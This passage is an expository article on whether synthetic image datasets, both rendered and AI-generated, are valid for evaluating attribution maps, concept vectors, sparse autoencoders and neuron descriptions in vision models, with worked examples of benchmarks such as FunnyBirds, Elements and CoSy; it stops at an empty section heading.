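# Validity of synthetic image datasets for testing interpretability and representation methods

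## Kinds of synthetic image datasets and what it means for one to be valid

A synthetic image dataset is a set of images that come from a computer program instead of a camera. Researchers use these datasets to test interpretability methods, which try to explain why a vision model gave a particular output, and representation methods, which describe how the model arranges images internally, including how close together or far apart they are. Nobody has a complete list of what is in a photograph, so it is hard to tell whether either kind of method got the right answer. With synthetic images, the researcher chooses at least part of the content. But researchers usually care about real dogs, birds or kitchen objects, and a result from synthetic images may not carry over to them.

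Suppose a researcher picks twelve animals, asks a text-to-image model (the *generator*) for 1,000 pictures of each, and feeds them into the vision model under study (the *tested model*). The tested model places the wolves close to the huskies. Three things could explain this, alone or together. Wolves and huskies do look alike. The tested model may respond strongly to grey fur, where another model would respond to the shape of the muzzle. The generator may produce huskies that look more wolfish than real ones, or set both animals in the same snowy forest.

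### Rendered, composited and generated images

Programs make images in roughly three ways, and the difference that matters here is how much of the content the researcher controls. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (Agarwal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares all three. Its purpose was to produce training data for object detectors, not to test interpretability, but its methods illustrate well what each technique lets the researcher control.

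Software makes a *rendered image* by computing how a 3D scene or a set of simple shapes would look from a chosen viewpoint. The researcher sets the objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera, and so knows their values exactly. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' methods, the rendering program Blender places 3D models of objects in front of panoramic images that also supply the light, then varies camera angle, zoom and exposure. The placement is random, so some objects float in mid-air, which shows that a property can be controlled exactly and still have an unrealistic value. A researcher who wanted rendered huskies would first need 3D models of huskies, probably many, because moving the camera only gives new views of the same dog.

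To make a *composited image*, a researcher cuts an object out of one picture and pastes it onto another background, usually blending the edges so that a model can't learn to spot the seam. The researcher controls which object appears, where, how large, and what stands behind or in front of it, but the object's look comes from the original photograph. Compositing is also fast. The plain cut-and-paste method produced about 25 images a second, some ten times faster than the alternatives in the same comparison. For the wolf problem, a researcher can paste one husky onto snow, grass and carpet and check whether changing the background makes the tested model place it farther from the wolves.

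A *generated image* is a sample from a learned model. The researcher controls a text prompt and a few settings, and the generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, so making 1,000 pictures of huskies takes almost no effort, but there is no exact record of what they contain. Agarwal and colleagues point out that generators do poorly at producing diverse images of objects that were rare in their training data, such as specialised medical equipment.

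These kinds can be combined. One pipeline in the same paper has a generator invent a scene around the outlines of arranged objects, then pastes the original objects back on top because the generated versions were often nonsensical. *A survey of synthetic data augmentation methods in computer vision* (2024) divides the field differently, with generative modelling, computer graphics, neural rendering and style transfer as its four main classes and no class for collage. The split into rendered, composited and generated images is more useful for questions of validity, because a researcher can vouch for different things in each.

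### How a generator turns a prompt into a picture

Most of the dispute is about generators. To build one, researchers add random noise to captioned photographs and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. After enough examples, the network can start from pure noise and remove it bit by bit until a picture appears.

To make an image of a husky, the system passes the prompt "a photo of a husky" through a *text encoder*, a network that turns text into vectors. Early generators used fairly small encoders. Recent ones often use a full language model, or a model of both language and images, as in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). Next the system needs some starting noise. The *random seed* only picks a reproducible sample of this noise and has no direct role in later steps, as *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*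 (2026) explains. With the same prompt, a new seed gives a different husky. Changing the prompt but keeping the seed also changes the picture, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes for several well-known generators.

The denoising loop then begins. The network predicts the noise from the noisy image and the prompt vectors, the sampler removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner image goes back into the network. Qwen-Image-2.0 does this 40 times, or 4 times in a faster version that the team trained to imitate the slow one. In most current systems, the loop runs on a *latent*, a compressed representation of the image, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Most leading systems are now trained with flow matching, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Their networks predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself,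 but the loop is otherwise much the same.

If the researcher uses one prompt for each of the twelve animals, fixed settings and a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, every difference among the 1,000 husky images comes from the starting noise, not from differences among 1,000 real dogs. The generator also may not receive the prompt the researcher typed, because many systems first rewrite short prompts into long ones. This can greatly improve how well the images match the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues trained a generator on long captions only, it scored 0.17 on a test of prompt-following with the original short prompts and 0.73 after a language model had expanded them. But the rewriter can also add details the researcher didn't choose. The one in Qwen-Image-2.0 learned to fill in details such as lighting, material and style, so "a photo of a husky" can become a paragraph that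 specifies a season and a time of day.

### The guidance formula

One setting deserves its own explanation because it comes up in nearly every argument about generated images. At each denoising step the network makes two predictions: e_cond with the prompt, and e_uncond with an empty prompt. The sampler then combines them:

e = e_uncond + s(e_cond − e_uncond)

The bracketed term is the change in the prediction due to the prompt, and the *guidance scale* s multiplies it. At s = 1 the e_uncond terms cancel, leaving e_cond with no extra push towards the prompt. Above 1, the result overshoots e_cond by design. Zeng and colleagues used a scale of 12 for sampling in their experiments. If the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, that scale gives 0.2 + 12 × 0.1 = 1.4, far outside the range between the two predictions.

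*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula in this form, but other papers define the guidance weight differently. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which introduced the technique, uses a weight w such that s = 1 + w, so w = 0 means no guidance. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses w for s itself, so w = 1 means no guidance, whereas in Ho and Salimans's notation it means s = 2.

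People increase guidance to make pictures match their prompts better, but this reduces variety, according to *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026). A toy example from Ho and Salimans shows a side effect closer to the wolf problem. They used three classes, each a round cloud of points on a plane. When they increased guidance, each class shrank into a smaller region and moved away from the other two. If something similar happens with animals, the distance between generated wolves and generated huskies depends partly on the guidance setting s, which has nothing to do with either animal or with the tested model.

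### What researchers measure in the tested model

An *embedding* is the vector a model uses to represent an image, often several hundred numbers long. Some models produce one for the whole image; for others, researchers average the vectors of the image's patches. The *class centroid* is the average embedding of all the images in a class. When the researcher reports that wolves lie near huskies, they most likely mean that the two centroids are close or point in nearly the same direction.

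A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's embeddings, without changing the model, to find out what information the embeddings carry. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which popularised linear probes, describes them as measuring only how well a flat boundary can separate the classes at a given layer. Researchers keep probes simple because, with a complicated one, it is hard to tell whether the accuracy comes from the embedding or the probe, as *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) explains. Researchers often take high accuracy as a sign that the information is present and readable, a practice that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) examines critically. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Understanding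 AI from the Inside*.

An *attribution map* shows how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. An attribution method takes a model and an input and returns one weight per input feature. For images, the features are pixels or patches, so the weights can be overlaid on the image as a heat map.

A *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is a direction in embedding space that represents a concept such as "striped" or "snowy". *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the original method, which trains a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of images that show the concept from those of images that don't, then takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. *ConEx* (2026) uses a shortcut, subtracting the mean embedding of the images without the concept from the mean embedding of the images with it. Both methods derive the CAV entirely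 from the example images, so using generated images can make it better or worse.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few learned features. Its encoder turns the embedding into a longer vector that is almost all zeros, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the embedding from that vector. Researchers hope that each non-zero entry stands for something a person could name, but this is hard to check. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) found that the usual scores for how interpretable these features are don't correlate with one another.

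Researchers mostly use one of two tools to compare whole arrangements of classes. One is a *similarity matrix*, a table with a row and a column for each class, where each cell shows how similar two classes' embeddings are. Twelve animals give 66 distinct pairs, so a researcher can compute the similarities once from generated images and once from photographs, then correlate the two lists.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compresses the comparison into a single number. Put the embeddings from two models into matrices X and Y, with one row per image and the same images in the same order, subtract each column's mean, and compute

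CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when the two clouds of points have the same shape apart from rotation and overall size. The requirement of matching rows is awkward here, since generated husky number 412 has no partner among the photographs. Using the twelve centroids as rows gets around that but creates a new problem. Twelve random points in several hundred dimensions all sit at nearly equal distances from one another, so any two such sets look alike, and the ordinary estimate of CKA comes out high even when the embeddings have nothing in common.

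### Four questions inside the word "valid"

People who disagree about whether a synthetic dataset is valid often mean different things by "valid." Validity involves at least four questions, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another.

*Is the stated correct answer correct?* The main attraction of synthetic data is that the answers are known. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for tabular data rather than images. Researchers who write the process that generates the data can compute exactly what they could only approximate with real data. The paper also repeats a warning that an explanation can be "true to the model" without being "true to the data", and vice versa. A researcher who pastes a husky onto snow knows that the snow is there, but not whether the tested model used it,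 so an attribution map that leaves the snow blank might be right. With generated images even the content is uncertain, because the label is only what the researcher asked for. If some of the "huskies" are really wolves, the husky and wolf centroids will be closer simply because both sets contain wolves.

The generated images should vary as real ones do. Real photographs of huskies include puppies, wet dogs, and dogs half hidden behind a sofa. If the generated ones show only adults in the snow, every label can be correct, but the centroid will still represent only a narrow part of the breed. The researcher can't easily check which husky images the generator was trained on because, as Zeng and colleagues note, many leading models have public weights but no account of their training data.

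*Does the tested model use the same evidence on real and generated images?* Even if the variety matches, the model might recognise generated huskies by some quirk of texture that photographs lack. One way to look for this is to compare a network's internal activations on matched pairs of real and generated images. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) describes a procedure that does this, generating a partner for each real image either from a prompt listing the scene and its objects or from that prompt plus the real image. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compute one concept activation vector (CAV) from real examples of a concept and another from generated examples. They measure the angle between the two CAVs and check whether both assign the concept the same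 importance for a class.

Another test is whether methods rank in the same order on synthetic images as on photographs. That is enough for someone choosing between two attribution methods, even if both score ten points higher on the synthetic images. Ranking is more forgiving than the other tests in one respect, since quite unrealistic images could pass it. But a correct ranking isn't enough to support the claim about wolves and huskies, because the dataset could still show huskies in the wrong settings. That claim needs correct labels, realistic variation and shared evidence.

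Researchers hold three broad views on these questions. Some think known answers matter most, because without them nobody can tell a correct explanation from one that only looks plausible. Others think generated images can replace photographs for much of this work, because generators have become so good and the right photographs are hard to collect. A third group thinks photographs must remain the standard, and that a result from synthetic images is provisional until someone has repeated it on real ones.

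## The case for datasets built with known answers

Researchers who put known answers first point out that a photograph doesn't come with a correct explanation to check a method against. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give an example from medicine. Suppose every X-ray that shows a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on those X-rays will learn to look for the cross. If an attribution map then highlights the cross, a doctor who expected it to highlight the tumour will call it a bad map, although it shows exactly what the network relied on.

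*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 scores for explanations. One way to test an explanation map without relying on people is to hide the pixels it marks as important and check whether the network's confidence falls. But a photograph with holes in it looks unlike the training images, so the network may be reacting to the holes. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) gives this as one reason for building a synthetic dataset.

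Useless attribution maps can also do well on some of the scores. Average Drop, a widely used one, measures how much confidence the model loses when everything outside the highlighted parts of an image is suppressed. If a map highlights the whole image, the model loses no confidence, so the map gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues tested an equally useless map, with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It scored about as well on Average Drop as the output of real attribution methods.

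The argument for synthetic datasets is that researchers can judge whether an explanation is right only if they already know the right answer, and that they can know it by building the images around it. This is hard to fault as a criticism of photographs. It is less obvious that synthetic images supply the right answer, and whether they do depends on how the dataset is designed.

### Three ways to build in an answer

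BAM, a dataset Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim released in 2019, puts objects from one photo collection onto scenes from another and labels both the object and the scene in each image. A researcher can train one model to name the object and another to name the scene, then explain both models' outputs for the same picture, such as a dog in a bamboo forest. The dog should get more weight in the explanation of the object model than in that of the scene model. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, this only compares models with each other. It doesn't establish how much weight the dog should get in either explanation.

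In CLEVR-XAI, by Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek (2020), a model is given a rendered scene of simple 3D shapes and has to answer a question about one object, such as what colour the small cylinder is. Researchers know which pixels belong to the cylinder, so they can check whether an attribution map highlights them.

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) designed *Two4Two* for experiments with people because they worried that participants bring their own knowledge to photographs. In an earlier study, some participants had begun reasoning about horse-riding equipment, which others knew little about. The dataset therefore uses two unfamiliar abstract animals, Peaky and Stretchy, each made of eight 3D blocks. Four blocks form a spine, and two at each end form arms. Both pairs of Stretchy's arms point outwards, while one of Peaky's pairs is shifted inwards. The researchers can make colour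 or rotation correlate with one animal. They also let the two animals' arm positions overlap slightly, so that the arms don't always identify the animal and the extra cue is useful.

Thirty people looked at a grid of these images, sorted by the model's score, and judged which patterns the model was using, with no other explanation to help them. While 83% correctly identified the arm position, only 43% noticed the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Later studies can use these figures as a baseline. If an explanation method is useful to people, well over half of them should notice the colour bias when they use it.

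### What the image contains and what the model uses

In all three designs, as with the husky pasted onto snow, the builder knows what is in the image but not what the model uses. A network might guess the cylinder's colour partly from the colours of the objects around it. In Two4Two, the overlap makes colour useful, but a particular network may still ignore it. A researcher who then marks down an explanation for leaving colour out makes the same mistake as the doctor with the X-ray.

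The people who build these datasets distinguish the truth about how the data were produced from the truth about how the model behaves. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues score explanations only against the second. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction as part of its case against BAM. Because BAM's pictures come from real photographs and contain complicated concepts such as "dog" and "bedroom", it is hard to establish how those concepts affect a model's predictions.

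One of the two main replies is to train the model on images where only one cue predicts the label, so a model with high accuracy must be using that cue. The other is to change something in the image and measure how the model responds.

### Leaving only one cue that works

Domeniconi and colleagues' own dataset is a clear example of the first reply. It has six classes: circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position, and sit on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes draw on the same backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds the models never saw in training, so the background carries no information about the class. The models still reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shape, and the correct attribution map should consist of the shape's pixels.

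Because the researchers knew the correct attribution map, they could test the scores that people use on photographs. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks, measured how closely each map matched the correct one, and checked which scores rose and fell with the match. Average Drop did worst, and ARCC, the researchers' own composite score, did best. Part of ARCC depends on what happens when the most and least important pixels are disturbed in turn. That part comes from ROAD, an existing score that did about as well as ARCC on FunnyBirds.

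This shows whether the model used the object or the background, but not which part of the object it used. A network can probably tell a filled triangle from a filled square by a corner or two, and an attribution method that correctly highlighted only those corners would lose points if the expected answer was the whole triangle. Domeniconi and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that the shape matches the model's evidence, which seems fair, but this remains an assumption when it comes to fine detail.

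Nicolson and colleagues' dataset, Elements, applies the same idea to concepts. Each image contains four flat objects. In the standard version, an object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures. Each combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", is a class. This gives 153 classes, and one image can belong to many of them. To get them all right, a network has to detect colour, shape and texture, and also which of these belong to the same object, since stripes on one object and a triangle elsewhere don't make a striped triangle. The researchers trained a small network to 99.98% accuracy on new images.

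They then tested concept activation vectors. For "red", the examples were images in which all four objects were red, with a random set of images for contrast. To find out whether red matters for a class, they used the standard TCAV score, which is the share of images in the class for which a tiny nudge to the embedding in the "red" direction would raise the model's output for that class. Random directions usually score close to 0.5, so a score well above that suggests that red counts in favour of the class.

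One problem was that the answer could depend on the layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" seemed to count in favour at one layer and against at the next, even though the network encoded shapes accurately at both. A researcher who tested only one layer would have reported one of these results without knowing about the other. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement across layers, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for an even split. The mean score was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, so the problem doesn't seem limited to coloured shapes.

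CAVs also picked up location. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the resulting direction mostly reflected the left side of the image, so it represented "stripes on the left" regardless of the researcher's label.

The most instructive experiment used three versions of a simpler dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The "red" and "triangle" directions had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two "red" directions would be.

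Even the small association in the second version was enough to give "red" a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that label. Nicolson and colleagues argue that the score is wrong. The network correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained striped triangles, so it was unlikely to be using red.

That inference is weak in the second version, where every red object is a triangle and redness is therefore reliable evidence of one. A network could use red as a second clue, recognise the green and blue triangles by their shape, and still make no mistakes. Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but not that it doesn't use it. Comparing its responses to a red striped square and a green striped square would help, except that the network never saw a red square in training and might respond oddly to one for that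 reason alone. The inference is much safer in the first version, where colour and shape are independent. The first reply therefore depends on how well the builder has removed every other useful cue.

### Changing the image and measuring the response

FunnyBirds was designed around the second reply. Hesse and colleagues drew a neutral bird body and parts to attach to it: 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These parts can form 2,592 birds, and the researchers picked 50 at random as classes. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert could identify the class 97.4% of the time.

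Some of the birds in the training images have parts missing. If a bird has no beak, several species may match the remaining parts, and the network learns to treat them as equally likely. When researchers later delete a beak to test the network, the result is a kind of image that was already in the training data. This removes the main objection to cutting regions out of photographs, which is that the network was never trained on such images.

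To score an explanation, they delete one part at a time and record how far the model's output for the correct species drops. That gives an order of importance for the five parts. Adding up the attribution map's values within each part gives the explanation's order. The score compares the two:

correctness = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation)

Suppose ranking the parts by drop puts the beak first, then wings, tail, eyes and feet, and the explanation's ranking is the same except that the beak and wings are swapped. The rank correlation is 0.9, so the score is 0.95. An explanation with a random order would score about 0.5 on average.

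Two other measures accompany this one. Completeness measures whether the parts an explanation marks as important are enough to keep the prediction, and whether deleting them changes it, with a penalty for marking parts that don't matter. Contrastivity measures whether the explanation changes correctly when it has to account for a different species. The test uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, and checks whether the explanation for each species favours the two parts it shares with the bird.

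Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. BagNet, a network that classifies an image from many small patches, scored highest overall. They suspect this is because it treats regions more independently, which is behaviour an attribution map can describe. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Every method was weak on correctness. They were fairly good at finding the parts that mattered but poor at ranking them by importance.

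They also examined ProtoPNet, a network meant to explain its decisions by matching patches of a test image to similar patches from training images. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 shared any bird part with their supposed match, and 26.3% showed no part of the bird. An earlier study with human participants had drawn a similar conclusion about ProtoPNet, but here the researchers could count the mismatches directly.

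In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues simplified this approach further. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, dropped three species that differed only in colour, and again removed parts to measure their importance. Since the correct answer comes from the model's own response to these removals, the model doesn't have to be perfect. Theirs had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89. Of the six attribution methods they tested, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did best, but averaged only 0.38 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and results varied greatly from image to image.

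The LIME method came last on that scale, with 0.29. On a second measure, which checks whether important pixels get higher values than randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.93, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were close to 0.5, the score a random map would get. LIME works on whole segments of an image, so it is good at avoiding the background even when it doesn't identify which part of the bird matters. Even with a known answer, researchers have to decide how to measure closeness to it, and here that choice moved LIME from last to first.

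Intervening on the model gives a much better answer than reading off the contents of the image, but some problems remain, the biggest of which is redundancy. Suppose a network can identify a bird from its beak alone or its wings alone. Deleting either part barely changes the output because the other is still there, so each gets an importance near zero although the network relies on the pair. This is plausible because the dataset contains only 50 of the 2,592 possible birds, so a few parts will often be enough to identify one. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting single parts assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. Their completeness measure partly compensates by accepting any set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species.

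The silhouette study also gives every pixel of a wing the same importance, so a map that highlights only the wing's edge scores lower even if the network uses only the edge. Training on incomplete birds works for a network that the researchers train themselves, but it reveals little about a model that someone else has already trained on photographs, and that is often the model people want to understand.

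An alternative is to swap a whole ingredient of the scene, which also works on existing models. *PUG* (2023), from Meta's research lab FAIR, describes several datasets made with the video-game software Unreal Engine. One of them, PUG: Animals, has 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, in every possible combination, for a total of 215,040 images. If a model recognises the elephant on a road and fails to recognise the same elephant in a museum, the change of background caused the failure. Photographs rarely allow that conclusion, because a photograph from a museum would also show a different elephant in a different pose. (The swap still can't tell whether the trouble lies in the museum's floor, its walls or its clutter.)

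The same dataset is useful for studying embeddings. Researchers can move a penguin from a village square to a restaurant, subtract the first image's embedding from the second's, and do the same with a cat. If the two difference vectors point the same way, the model represents the change of background in the same way for both animals. Across nine models that match images with text, the average cosine similarity of such vectors was 0.78 for backgrounds, 0.15 for textures and 0.06 for sizes, where 1 means the same direction. If the wolf and husky pictures both have snow behind the animals, the snow probably shifts both centroids in much the same direction, and some of their closeness will be due to the snow.

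### Known objects for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a different sort of known answer, because their features have no labels. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve datasets of 2,000 collages each. Every collage contains four different objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. An existing vision model turns the images into embeddings, and an SAE is trained on them with exactly as many features as there are objects in the set. Ideally, each object gets its own feature.

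For each object j, the researchers look for the single feature i and threshold λ that best predict whether the object is in the image:

accuracy of j = the maximum, over i and λ, of P[(zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ]

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i, and yⱼ records whether object j is present. The final score is the average over objects. Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.80 and 0.83 on four vision models. The archetypal SAE, whose feature directions must be weighted averages of real embeddings, scored 0.95 to 0.96.

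The baseline for those scores is a feature that never fires, which is right whenever the object is missing. If the objects appear equally often, each is missing from 56% of the images when there are 9 objects and 80% when there are 20, so this feature scores 0.56 and 0.80. If the twelve datasets cover each size from 9 to 20 once, its average score is about 0.71. The ordinary SAEs got about a third of the way from this baseline to a perfect score, and the archetypal one got more than four fifths of the way, a larger difference than the raw scores suggest.

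An SAE might fail to find the rubies because the vision model never represented them separately. The archetypal SAE's high score mostly rules that out, since a method can only recover information that is in the embeddings. As with a probe, that doesn't show that the vision model uses the information. The test is also easier than analyzing real photographs, because the researchers told each SAE how many objects there were, while nobody knows how many concepts a model represents across a million photographs.

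### The price in realism

Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark XAI-Bench uses tables of numbers, write that there is almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real data, and that anyone who wants known answers has to give up some realism. As a compromise, they imitated a wine-quality dataset by copying the correlations among its 11 measurements and rating each synthetic wine based on the most similar real ones. This is feasible for 11 measurements, but nobody can write down the equivalent correlations for photographs of huskies.

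Hesse and colleagues tested how much the lack of realism matters by adding real backgrounds and textured parts to their birds. The results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is encouraging, but the test covered only the kind of realism that a network can ignore. All the birds of one species still had the same beak. The images in PUG: Animals look far more like photographs, but the dataset has the same limitation because it uses one 3D model for each kind of animal.

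Perhaps the best use of these datasets is to find out how a method can fail and then look for the same failure in photographs. Nicolson and colleagues did this with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They had seen in the synthetic shapes of Elements that CAVs can mix concepts together, so they checked for this in skin photographs, which had no known answers, by comparing the CAVs for 12 clinical features of lesions. When they used images without the feature as the contrast set, the CAVs for the "regular" and "irregular" versions of a feature were often each other's closest match, though the two mean opposite things. They concluded that the scores based on those CAVs couldn't be interpreted.

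## The case for generated images in place of photographs

Unlike the rendered birds of Hesse and colleagues, generated images look enough like photographs that a researcher can run an existing network on them without modifying it.

Generated images also cover far more subjects than any photo collection. Suppose a researcher suspects that part of a network responds to wet fur. ImageNet has no class for wet fur, but a generator can produce fifty pictures of it within minutes. It can even depict things that nobody has photographed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, which would help test whether a model relies on the crown or merely recognises the blue jay.

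People who favour substitution need the tested model to respond to a generated husky much as it responds to a photographed one, even if the generated image isn't a perfect copy of a photograph. Anyone with photographs of huskies can check whether it does. If the check succeeds for many things that people have photographed, it seems reasonable to trust generated images of things they haven't. Much of the case depends on this extrapolation.

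### How CoSy scores the description of a neuron

A *neuron* is a single unit of a network. For each image it produces a number, its *activation* (or a grid of numbers, which researchers average). Several methods attach a short description to a neuron, such as "polka dots". To check that description with photographs, a researcher would need a set labelled "polka dots", and for an arbitrary phrase there usually isn't one. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates the images instead.

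They put the description into a prompt, generate 50 images and record the neuron's activation on each. Then they do the same for a control set of photographs, typically the validation images from the dataset on which the network was trained. If the description is right, the generated images should activate the neuron more strongly than the controls. One score is the *area under the curve*, or AUC:

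AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m)

Here a is the activation on one of the n control photographs and b is the activation on one of the m generated images. A score of 1 means that every generated image beats every photograph, and 0.5 is about what an irrelevant description would get. The other score is the *mean activation difference*, or MAD:

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

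Suppose the activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four photographs and 2.5 and 4 on two generated images. The generated image has the higher activation in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The mean activation is 3.25 on the generated images and 1.5 on the photographs, and the standard deviation on the photographs is 1.29, so the MAD is about 1.36. If the 4 became a 40, the AUC would stay the same and the MAD would rise to about 15.3.

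Kopf and colleagues ran several checks before relying on these scores. They generated 50 images for each of 50 ImageNet classes with every combination of five prompts and two generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Cascade. They then compared the images with photographs of the same class using embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Images from SDXL with the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the class name, were most similar to the photographs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72. A prompt asking for a painting gave 0.64.

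The next test used output neurons, which each stand for one class, so the right description is known. It covered four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet18, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet and ViT-B/16), again with 50 classes and 50 generated images per class. The median activation was slightly higher on generated images than on photographs of the same class, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

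The most important check compared descriptions using the true class names with descriptions using randomly chosen ones. For ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 for true names and 0.47 for random ones. For the other three networks, it was 0.99 for true names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random ones. Changing the generator's random seed had little effect.

CoSy's scores clearly separate right descriptions from wrong ones when the description is an ImageNet class, but descriptions of hidden neurons are harder to evaluate. Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare three description methods on the second-to-last layers of six networks. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96, while MILAN stayed between 0.44 and 0.65. But MILAN tends to produce descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which a generator can't draw reliably. Kopf and colleagues answer that people should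 be able to understand an explanation, so difficulty in drawing a description is also evidence about the description's quality. That is fair for "nothing", but people can easily understand "white areas". A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the generator failed to draw it, and someone has to look at the images to find out which.

### Generated concepts against photographed controls

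A high score is also ambiguous. The concept images are all generated and the controls are all photographs, so the two sets differ in origin as well as content. A neuron that responds to something typical of generated images, perhaps smooth textures or dramatic lighting, would score well with any description. If its activation averages 1.0 on the control photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.0 on generated images regardless of their content, its MAD will be 2 for "husky", "teapot" and every other description. That is higher than the 1.67 averaged by the best method in the CoSy comparison on ViT-B/16.

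The check with random descriptions partly rules this out. If output neurons generally preferred generated images, the images generated from random descriptions would have scored well above 0.5, but they did no better than photographs. This is good evidence about the average output neuron but weaker evidence about any particular one, because the random scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. It is hard to tell whether a high score came from the images looking generated or from a real resemblance between two classes.

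Output neurons are also the least likely to show the problem. Training pushes the "coffee mug" neuron to respond the same way to every picture of a mug, whatever its style. It doesn't directly push hidden neurons to be this consistent, and people need CoSy for hidden neurons because output neurons already have names.

The overlap between activations on generated images and photographs is weaker evidence of equivalence than it appears. Kopf and colleagues call the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation. But that standard deviation measures variation among the 50 classes, and a consistent difference between the two kinds of image could easily be smaller. Men's and women's heights also overlap considerably, although their averages differ. To establish equivalence, a researcher would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the actual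 difference is smaller, allowing for uncertainty. Even that wouldn't show that the network responds to the same features in both kinds of image.

*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* provides some direct evidence about hidden neurons. It compares 793 photographs of scenes with generated counterparts, using the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene-recognition network. When the generator worked from a text prompt alone, 42 neurons were less active on average for the generated images. That number rose to 53 when the generator also received the photograph. Compressing or slightly blurring the photographs didn't fully reproduce the pattern, so poorer image quality is probably not the whole explanation. Differences in content may be part of it, because a prompt that lists the objects in a room doesn't specify their arrangement. The images generated from both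 prompt and photograph kept the photograph's layout, but some were visibly distorted.

If hidden neurons respond more weakly to generated images, CoSy will tend to score correct descriptions too low, which is the opposite of the original worry. But 22 neurons were not less active on the images made from text alone, so the error could raise one neuron's score and lower another's. This is a problem for a method that scores neurons one at a time.

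A better control set would be generated images of other concepts, made with the same generator, prompt wording and settings. In the example above, the husky images and the new controls would both average 2.0, and the MAD would fall from 2 to 0. Where photographs of the concept exist, a researcher can also check that the gap between generated huskies and other generated images is about equal to the gap between photographed huskies and other photographs. CoSy already has most of what this requires. For each hidden neuron, a researcher could subtract the average score of many random descriptions from the score of the proposed one.

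Neuroscientists who use generated images also have to choose controls. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes the preferences of monkey visual neurons in words, generates images from the descriptions, and compares the neurons' predicted responses to these images and to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It shifts, rotates and rescales the generated images to fit each neuron, so it does the same to a set of random photographs as a control. This control tests whether the changes alone can raise the response, but not whether the look of generated images can, because the control images are still photographs.

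### What later work found about CoSy's scores

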